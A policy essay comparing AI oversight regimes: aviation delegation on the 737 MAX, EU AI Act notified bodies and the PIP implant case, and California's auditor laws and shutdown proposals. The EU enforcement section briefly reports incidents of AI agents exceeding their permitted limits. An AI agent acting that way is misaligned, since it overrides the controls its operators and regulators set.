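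Supporters of delegation argue that no regulator can employ enough engineers to check a modern airliner, and that a system's designers understand it best. The FAA's review of the MAX supports the first claim, because it took 20 months even though most of the design was already familiar. The audit also found that the FAA's Boeing office struggled to do its own certification work while supervising Boeing's.

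The second claim also holds up fairly well. In 2012, more than four years before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's staff discovered that a false activation of MCAS could be catastrophic. They had the expertise, but the finding did not reach anyone who was independent of the company and had the power to act on it. Reports from delegated staff are least reliable when a problem would cost their employer money. Admitting that MCAS was dangerous could have led to expensive pilot training, which Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid.

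Abolishing delegation would not have solved this problem by itself, because an FAA engineer checking the system would have started from the same outdated safety assessment. The FAA's engineers did not know about the stronger MCAS even though its test pilots did. An international panel of aviation authorities, quoted in the House report, concluded that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through unconnected groups.

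Delegation seems most defensible for familiar parts, where the regulator can judge whether the manufacturer's conclusions are plausible. It was a poor choice for software that could move the stabiliser against the pilots' wishes. The delegation should also have lapsed automatically when MCAS became more powerful, so that Boeing would have had to request it again and explain why the system had changed.

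### Limits of the comparison with AI

Aviation regulators have agreed numerical limits on risk. Boeing dismissed one combination of sensor faults as "extremely improbable", a technical term that means roughly once in a billion flight hours. The FAA engineer who drafted the March analysis could compare the risk with a guideline and write that it was 13 times as high. Nobody has agreed an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure for a frontier model, so an engineer worried about a model has no official limit to compare its risk with. Agreed limits offer only partial protection, however, because the December projection was also a precise figure, yet it depended on a guess about pilots.

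An aircraft type is also more stable than an AI system. Every MAX had the same MCAS software, so an accident in Indonesia was evidence about aircraft in Ethiopia. AI developers may update a model every few weeks, and customers connect it to different tools, so an incident at one company may reveal little about the risk at another. There is no accepted standard for when a changed model counts as a new type. The FAA has one for aircraft but still missed the importance of MCAS.

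Boeing's delegated staff exercised a public power, which the FAA could take back and did for the MAX's design changes. But a company that assesses its own AI model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, normally does so on its own authority. A government that distrusts the assessment needs the legal power to demand another one and engineers who can carry it out.

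## The EU AI Act: private certifiers under public supervision

Under the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, private companies independent of the developer will certify some high-risk AI systems, and national authorities will supervise those companies. EU countries have certified medical devices and lifts this way for decades. In contrast, the FAA issued the 737 MAX's certificate itself but let Boeing's employees check much of the aircraft. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models do not provide for certificates.

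The certification rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for AI with sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the Act now reads.

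### Which systems need an outside assessor

Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses it. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside assessment under the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, policing and border control.

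Only some of these systems need a notified body, the Act's term for an authorised private certifier:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that fully follows the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Article 43(1) |
| Biometric system that does not, or for which no such standards exist | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system | Article 43(1) |
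| Any other use in Annex III | The provider alone | Article 43(2) |
| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | Article 43(3) |

A provider can also decide that a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task (Article 6(3)). The provider must document its reasons and register the system, but it does not need anyone's approval.

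AI that serves as a safety component in a water supply falls under Annex III, so its provider would assess it without an outside certifier. The water utility described earlier connected a general chatbot to its control room. If that made the chatbot high-risk, Article 25 would treat the utility as the provider, and it would have to do the assessment. The utility knows its control room well but knows little about the model. Article 25(2) requires the original developer to help with documents and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

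The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but Article 43(6) requires it to consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### How a company becomes a notified body

A certifier applies to the *notifying authority* in its own country (Article 29). Article 31 requires it to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgement. It needs permanent staff who understand AI, and liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

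If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the certifier holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents (Article 30). The Commission settles any objection.

A provider chooses and pays its certifier, called a notified body, so certifiers compete for business from the companies they assess. After designating a certifier, the notifying authority can demand its files, including documents from providers (Article 34(3)), and must investigate if it has good reason to think the certifier is failing. If the national authority does not act, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself (Article 37). Without this power, a country might be lenient with a certifier that brings it business, even though people across the EU rely on the certificates.

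Under Article 43(3), certifiers that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Recital 18 of the amending regulation describes the power to make these assessments as lasting 18 months. On that reading, a certifier still waiting for designation would lose the power six months before the duties for products begin.

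### Certificates and later changes to the system

Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the technical documentation for the particular system and the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI. The notified body runs its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model only after other reasonable methods have failed to establish whether the system complies with the Act.

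Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I systems, and the notified body can renew them after a reassessment (Article 44(2)). A system can change a great deal in that time, so the Act requires a new assessment after any *substantial modification* (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that meets the following condition:

not planned in the original assessment, and (affects compliance or changes the intended purpose)

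Suppose a company sells certified software that detects anger in the voices of callers to a bank. If the company starts selling it to insurers to detect fraud, the software needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed. The software does not need one if it keeps learning from new calls within limits that the company set out in its original documents. If the company replaces the underlying model, the software needs a new assessment if the change affects compliance, but determining whether it does is partly the purpose of the assessment.

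The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides what to do (Annex VII, point 4.7). But if the provider doesn't recognise that a change matters, the notified body could be as uninformed as the FAA's engineers were about MCAS.

Systems already on sale when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly (Article 111(2)). If one unit was sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. The exemption spares companies from certifying old products all at once, but gives them a reason to delay a redesign that would make a product safer.

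### Who may withdraw a certificate

If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets (Article 44(3)). The response must be proportionate. The article uses the word "shall", although the summary on the European Commission's *Article 44* page uses "can".

The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and an appeal procedure must be available. Article 44 does not specify who hears the appeal or whether a suspension continues during the appeal. It also does not specify who may appeal, so it is unclear whether an injured person could challenge a decision to leave a certificate in force.

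A notified body can probably withdraw a certificate for a system that never met the requirements, although the words "no longer meets" seem to exclude that case. Article 36 refers separately to certificates that were "unduly issued", and it would be strange if a notified body could withdraw a certificate only when the system had once met the requirements.

Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and can ban it if the provider does not comply. Withdrawing a *system* means keeping it from further customers, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it (Article 3). Only a recall would disconnect a model that a utility was already using. Deployers must also stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk (Article 26(5)).

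A notified body that withdraws a certificate must tell its notifying authority and the other notified bodies (Article 45), which makes it harder for the provider to take the same system to another body that doesn't know about the withdrawal. The provider must inform deployers when it corrects or withdraws a system (Article 20), but the Act does not require the notified body to warn them directly.

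### When the certifier loses its designation

Suppose that on 1 March 2029 an authority withdraws a certifier's designation because its staff skipped tests. The certifier has 30 certificates in force, four of them for systems it never tested properly. Article 36 then requires the following:

- By 11 March, the certifier tells the providers.
- By 1 June, the authority reports to the Commission and the other member states on how the certificates are affected, assuming it announced the withdrawal on the day.
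- The authority sets a deadline for the certifier to suspend or withdraw the four unduly issued certificates.
- The other 26 stay valid until 1 December, but only if the authority in the provider's country confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for it in writing.
- The new notified body finishes its own assessment by 1 March 2030. The authority in the provider's country can extend the certificates by three months at a time to cover the gap.

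If the authority only suspends or restricts a certifier's designation, the certificates can stay valid in two cases. In the first, the authority confirms within a month that there is no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the certifier's problems. In the second, the certifier issues no new certificates affected by the suspension, and either it or a temporary replacement keeps monitoring the existing ones. A certifier that plans to close must give its customers a year's notice.

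These rules keep 26 providers from being penalised for their certifier's mistakes. But they work only if another notified body has enough staff to take over the work at short notice. Otherwise, sound certificates will lapse along with the bad ones.

### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system from 1997. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also approved the design documents. Those documents described a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

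TÜV had certified PIP's procedures and a design on paper, not the finished implants. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that his staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The fraud came to light in March 2010, when French health inspectors visited the factory after reports that an unusually high number of implants had ruptured. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

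Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that TÜV could have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required of TÜV.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (Case C-219/15, February 2017), the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a negligent one has to compensate them. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

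The court was interpreting a 1993 directive that said notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits, so it had little room to make them compulsory. But a duty triggered by evidence does little when the manufacturer is hiding the evidence, and a certifier that examines less is less likely to find a reason to investigate further.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay about €60 million in provisional compensation to some 20,000 women. France's highest civil court overturned the Aix ruling in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

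A woman's chance of compensation from the certifier therefore depended partly on where she sued, although the same certifier had approved all the implants. People harmed by certified AI systems could face the same problem. Article 31 requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it does not set an amount or define when an injured person can claim against them.

### What medical device law changed

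The EU replaced the directive with Regulation 2017/745, which took effect for medical devices in May 2021. A notified body must now audit the manufacturer at least once a year, and at least once every five years it must visit unannounced and test samples. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material the manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices. That is close to the check Schmitt said TÜV should have made.

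The stricter law also created a shortage of certifiers. The European Commission acknowledged in its proposal to revise the regulation that very few notified bodies had been designated when the rules took effect. It has since counted 51 for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests such as blood tests. The EU extended the transition period to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device, because it feared hospitals would run out of critical products.

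*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets uniform procedures for these notified bodies. It includes deadlines for assessments and rules on when those deadlines are paused, according to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*. Most of the regulation applies from 25 February 2027, and notified bodies must publish annual reports from 2028.

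The AI Act uses notified bodies but leaves out some of the protections added after PIP. Annex VII requires periodic audits and lets the notified body enter the provider's premises and run extra tests. It does not specify how often audits must happen or require unannounced visits or a minimum number of tests. The medical device regulation's stricter rules still apply to AI in medical devices, but not to a biometric system that is not part of a regulated product.

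An AI company could commit a fraud like PIP's by documenting one model and running another. An auditor could catch this by arriving unannounced and comparing the digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the certified one. The auditor would also need server records, since a company could switch models for the visit.

AI certification may face a shortage of certifiers too. In May 2026 Team-NB, an association of medical device certifiers, complained that countries had largely wasted almost two years in which they should have been setting up procedures to designate AI notified bodies. It thought one extra year for AI in products was too little. Its members have an interest in easier designation, but the EU also cited these slow preparations as a reason for postponing the rules.

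### General-purpose models

Under Article 51, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will (Article 52). The provider must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents (Article 55). It does not need approval from a notified body or the Commission to release the model.

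Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission a report on each model's risks and safeguards and to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a shortage could leave a new and more dangerous model without an outside check.

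Providers may use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they do. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code through a binding act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate (Article 56(6)). A provider that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

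Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, using the following powers:

- *Article 91:* It can demand documents and information.
- *Article 92:* It can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it received is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks.
- *Article 93:* It can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
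- *Article 101:* It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, describes the same powers as the end of a grace period for providers. A single authority, the Commission, can test a model and take it off the market without waiting for a certifier to withdraw a certificate. The drawback is that no certificate expires and forces a new review, so a model stays available until the Commission decides to act.

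The Commission will also act as a certifier in some cases. The Commission's AI Office supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group developed both the model and the system. If such a system needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission will carry it out, according to recital 35 of the amending regulation. It would then be supervising a system it had approved itself, and would have to admit its own mistake to withdraw the approval.

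### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

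In September the Commission linked its requests to incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their permitted limits, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so it does not have to rely only on the companies' accounts. It does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers yet.

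Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with model providers. PIP's employees knew about the industrial silicone for years, and a safe way to report it might have exposed the fraud sooner. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects the model's provider of breaking the rules (Article 89(2)).

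Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves that it complies could hurt a business more than a fine. Such an order could also hurt customers who did nothing wrong, which may make the Commission reluctant to issue one without strong evidence.

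Gathering that evidence will take specialists. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the office has support from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Under recital 29 of the amending regulation, the Commission should give the office enough permanent technical staff, but the recital gives no number.

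## California's AI auditor laws: who may audit, who chooses and who pays

The EU authorises private certifiers and requires some developers to use them. California now regulates private AI auditors too, but no developer there has to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which will require certain auditors to register with the state, and SB 813, which lets auditors with proven expertise seek a higher, voluntary status as an independent verification organization (IVO).

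Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said nobody could expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article's title is misleading, because SB 813 expressly creates no duty to be audited. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls SB 813 a voluntary framework.

### Registration and designation

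According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registration law applies to *covered AI audits*, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an outside audit of whether they do would be covered. An evaluator who only measures whether a model can find security holes probably would not have to register.

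An auditor registers by giving the state's Government Operations Agency its name, the laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and a written procedure that explains the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency publishes these details and issues a number. The law requires auditors to use competent staff but does not require the agency to check this before registering them, so registration is not accreditation. The agency must publish a disclaimer that the state does not endorse registered auditors. Customers may never see it, because auditors must show the number, but not the disclaimer, in advertising for covered audits.

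IVO designation comes closer to accreditation. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an applicant to show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of systems in operation, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. The agency could also ask whether anyone has audited the applicant's benchmarks, since such an audit would have been useful for SWE-bench Verified.

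Before the agency sets its criteria for auditors, it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies will therefore help decide who is qualified to audit them. They have knowledge the agency needs, and a company might object if a rival's proposed rules suited only that rival.

BSA, a software industry association, argued that California should decide where it needs independent verification before regulating the organisations that might provide it. It also warned that the state could favour particular methods and benchmarks too early. That worry is reasonable, since OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after about five months. SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly but does not specify how often.

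The law is also somewhat unclear about who can apply. It defines an IVO as an auditor who conducts covered audits, but under a later clause an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The agency will have to decide whether a group like METR, which mostly measures what models can do, could qualify.

### What the auditor reports, and to whom

An auditor who completes a covered audit must give the company a signed and dated report. Besides the scope and the results, the report has to include:

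- the documents needed to show how the auditor reached the results;
- measures that would fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the company has followed its own safety standards, so far as the audit covers them;
- the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access.

In the water-plant example, an auditor whose scope included industrial use would have had to report that nobody had tested the model inside a control room. But the report would have gone to the company, which already knew. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so the utility and the insurer might never have seen this finding.

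IVOs must also report to the agency and the Legislature every year. These reports cover their methods, governance and funding, not their findings about particular models. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security information if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years.

Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. If a benchmark proved faulty, an investigator could use these files to find which audits had relied on it, but would have to go to each auditor separately because neither law creates a central list.

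### The independence rules

A registered auditor may not take on a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the same company. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for what the audit covers.

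The rules on leaving for a job at the audited company are weaker. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating within days of signing the report. An auditor who hopes for an offer may be lenient with the company before any job is discussed.

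Both laws let the audited company pay its auditor. SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO charges reasonable market rates and whether it refuses payment that depends on the result. Refusing such payment rules out a bonus for a favourable opinion, but the auditor still knows the company can hire someone else next year.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who comply with their profession's own standards as having met its rules on independence. It also treats them as having met its rules on reports if their report covers the required subject matter. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and tells the agency what action it took.

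### When an auditor loses its status

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the agency's website, and an auditor may not punish employees who do so. The agency can then investigate. It may remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

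SB 813 leaves it to the agency to set the procedure for suspending or terminating an IVO. The agency must take into account failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

Neither law deals with the reports that an auditor signed before being removed. The EU AI Act at least separates a failed certifier's unduly issued certificates from the rest and sets deadlines for dealing with both. In California, a company could keep showing customers an audit report after the state had removed the auditor who wrote it. The agency can adopt regulations under AB 1405, and could perhaps use them to make a removed auditor notify every company it had audited.

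### An audit as evidence in court

Earlier versions of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given private bodies much more power. They would have let the attorney general designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organisations would have certified AI models and decertified those that did not meet their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

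The enacted law has no such presumption and does not empower IVOs to certify models. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favour.

The clause refers to whether an audit was performed, not to what it found, so a developer might cite an audit that went badly. The injured person's lawyers would presumably ask for the report, though, and an unrepaired deficiency listed in it could harm the developer more than having no audit. A cautious company might therefore commission a narrow audit that is unlikely to find much.

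### The deadlines after the September order

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. On 18 September, Newsom moved the deadline for the criteria to 1 May 2027 and the deadline for the registry to 1 December 2027 in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). Mondaq gives both new dates for the registry, but the order sets only the December date for it.

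The order does not mention the ban on unregistered audits, which still begins on 1 January 2029. Registration will therefore be voluntary for the 13 months before the ban. The independence rules and the required report contents bind only registered auditors, so the least careful auditors can avoid them during that period by not registering.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, before either of the new deadlines. His order creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the state, and his successor could change it. If that happened, the later deadlines in the two laws would still apply.

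### The recommendations of November 2026

The September order also asked the agency to work with national experts on stronger laws. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the order did not require companies to install an emergency shutoff. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year.

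The state released the experts' recommendations on 18 November. They come from a panel of four and would need new legislation. Random Lengths News names the four as Jason Goldman, formerly of Google and Twitter, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Rob Reich of Stanford University. The main differences from current law are as follows:

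| Question | Laws signed in September 2026 | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a frontier developer need an audit? | No | Yes, during training, development and deployment |
| Who sets the standards? | Auditors use recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist | The state sets minimum standards, and licensed IVOs turn them into tests |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The state should consider assigning one |
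| Who pays the auditor? | The company may pay | The company may pay, with a surcharge that funds public computing |
| Who must receive the findings? | The company | State regulators, without redactions |
| Can the state halt a model at once? | No | Yes, in an emergency |

CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or technical expertise. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more AI.

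The emergency power has several safeguards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control. Their order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

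These proposals would license auditors rather than models. If the state revoked an auditor's licence, every model that auditor had examined would stay in use unless the state also ordered a shutdown or required a new audit.

Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". His promise does not include compulsory audits or assigned auditors, the two recommendations that would change auditors' incentives most.

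### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's laws by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. Frontier developers sell their models nationwide, so an audit duty in one state could create work for auditors across the country, even if California's audits stay voluntary.

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Because of the word "or", a company could keep its promise by hiring only an evaluator, without anyone judging whether its practices were good enough.

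### Competing verifiers and the credit rating agencies

Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic described the idea behind SB 813, a system of licensed private regulators, in 2023. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, later promoted a similar plan, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Hadfield also sat on the November panel, so the panel's support for licensed IVOs is not a wholly independent endorsement.

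Under the plan that Keller Scholl describes and criticises in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers. Developers who join need certification from one of these verifiers and receive some protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes can lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also penalise developers. Supporters expect competition to make each verifier improve its tests. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, hopes the system will "insulate the facts" from politics.

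The plan is attractive to governments that cannot hire enough engineers, a problem that both the FAA and the EU's AI Office have faced. Scholl objects that companies free to choose their verifier would look for a lenient one. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to grade each bundle. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had approved these agencies, much as California would approve IVOs. But an agency that insisted on accurate grades would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad grades came about a decade later and never threatened any agency's survival.

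The accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a partial counterexample, because it lost its clients after fraud came to light at Enron, an energy company it audited. Supporters of competing verifiers could argue that fear of a similar fate would keep verifiers honest. Scholl replies that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

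The difficulty may be greater for AI auditors than it was for rating agencies. A rating agency had many bundles to grade, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor could lose much of its income by offending one of them. Bad loans also default sooner or later and expose the bad grade, whereas a lenient audit of a dangerous model may never come to light if nobody misuses the model in the way the auditor overlooked.

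The enacted version of SB 813 gives companies less reason to shop for a lenient verifier than the plan Scholl criticised did, because an IVO's opinion gives them only uncertain help in court. Compulsory verification would strengthen that incentive. If a developer could not release a model without a favourable opinion, delay might cost it far more than the audit, so it would have a strong reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

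### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

Suppose an auditor expects to lose *R* in future fees if it gives a client a bad report. If it gives a lenient report instead, there is a probability *q* that somebody will expose it, which would cost the auditor *L*. Looking only at money, the auditor does better by being strict when:

qL > R

If the client pays $3 million a year and would otherwise stay for five years, *R* is $15 million. A fine of $745,000 could not outweigh that even if exposure were certain. If the auditor would lose a licence worth $200 million in future business if exposed, being strict is more profitable once *q* exceeds 7.5 per cent.

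So a revocable licence can help a great deal, but only if someone checks enough audits to keep *q* well above zero. This is one argument for an inspectorate for auditors. The state must also be willing to revoke the licence. That would be difficult if it had licensed only three IVOs and every developer needed one, because revoking one licence would overload the other two. The EU has had to extend deadlines for medical devices because it had too few certifiers.

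### Auditors assigned by the state

Assignment deals directly with the problem of choice. Suppose each of three auditors has an independent 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe model. An unsafe model sent to one of them at random has a 20 per cent chance of passing. A developer that can approach all three in turn, and use whichever favourable report it gets, will succeed with this probability:

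1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent

Auditors with similar methods would make the same mistakes more often, so the true gap might be smaller. The calculation also suggests that a cheaper, partial remedy would be to require auditors to tell the state whenever they begin an audit and whenever a client ends one early, so that abandoned audits leave a record. AB 1405 contains no such rule.

Scholl notes that random assignment would remove the competition that was supposed to improve the auditors' tests. An auditor that receives the same share of work regardless of quality has little reason to invest in better methods. The state could instead give auditors a test model with a deliberately planted fault and send more work to those that find it, so that auditors compete to satisfy the state rather than the developer.

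Assigning auditors would take skilled staff, whom the state might lack. A governor who wanted a favourable result could also pressure the officials who make the assignments, though publishing the assignment rule in advance would reduce that risk. In specialist fields, such as testing whether models can help people develop biological weapons, there may be only one or two qualified groups, in which case assignment would make little difference.

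### Pooled fees and rotation

With pooled fees, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors. Pooling changes very little if developers still choose their own auditors, because an auditor that loses a client also loses its share of the fund. It therefore works only if auditors are assigned to developers. Combining pooling with assignment would let the state pay for a longer audit when an auditor found something worrying, without asking the developer's permission.

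California has not proposed such a fund. The surcharge in the November recommendations would support CalCompute, a public computing service, and companies would go on paying auditors directly. The registration fees under AB 1405 could not pay for audits either, because the law caps them at the reasonable cost of running the registry.

Neither of California's laws requires rotation, where an auditor must hand a client over to another auditor after a fixed number of years. An auditor in its final year with a client has less to lose by being strict, and one that expects a successor to look through its files has a reason to be careful. But a new auditor has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and those systems change quickly. An auditor that stays can use what it learned from one model to judge the next, as METR has often done.

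Rotation also works poorly in a small market. With six developers and three auditors, each auditor would soon want work from developers it had audited before, and the others might avoid it if it had a reputation for severity. Rotation would probably be more useful if the state assigned auditors, because it would stop the state from sending the same auditor to the same developer every year.

### Auditors who refuse payment

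METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but that it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this free access, along with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers keep working with them.

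An auditor that refuses a developer's money can therefore still depend on the developer for access. If METR lost access to a company's unreleased models, it could not do much of its work on that company. Refusing payment also makes it harder for an auditor to grow. A nonprofit funded by donations can review a few companies in depth, but it would struggle to audit every developer each year if the law required it.

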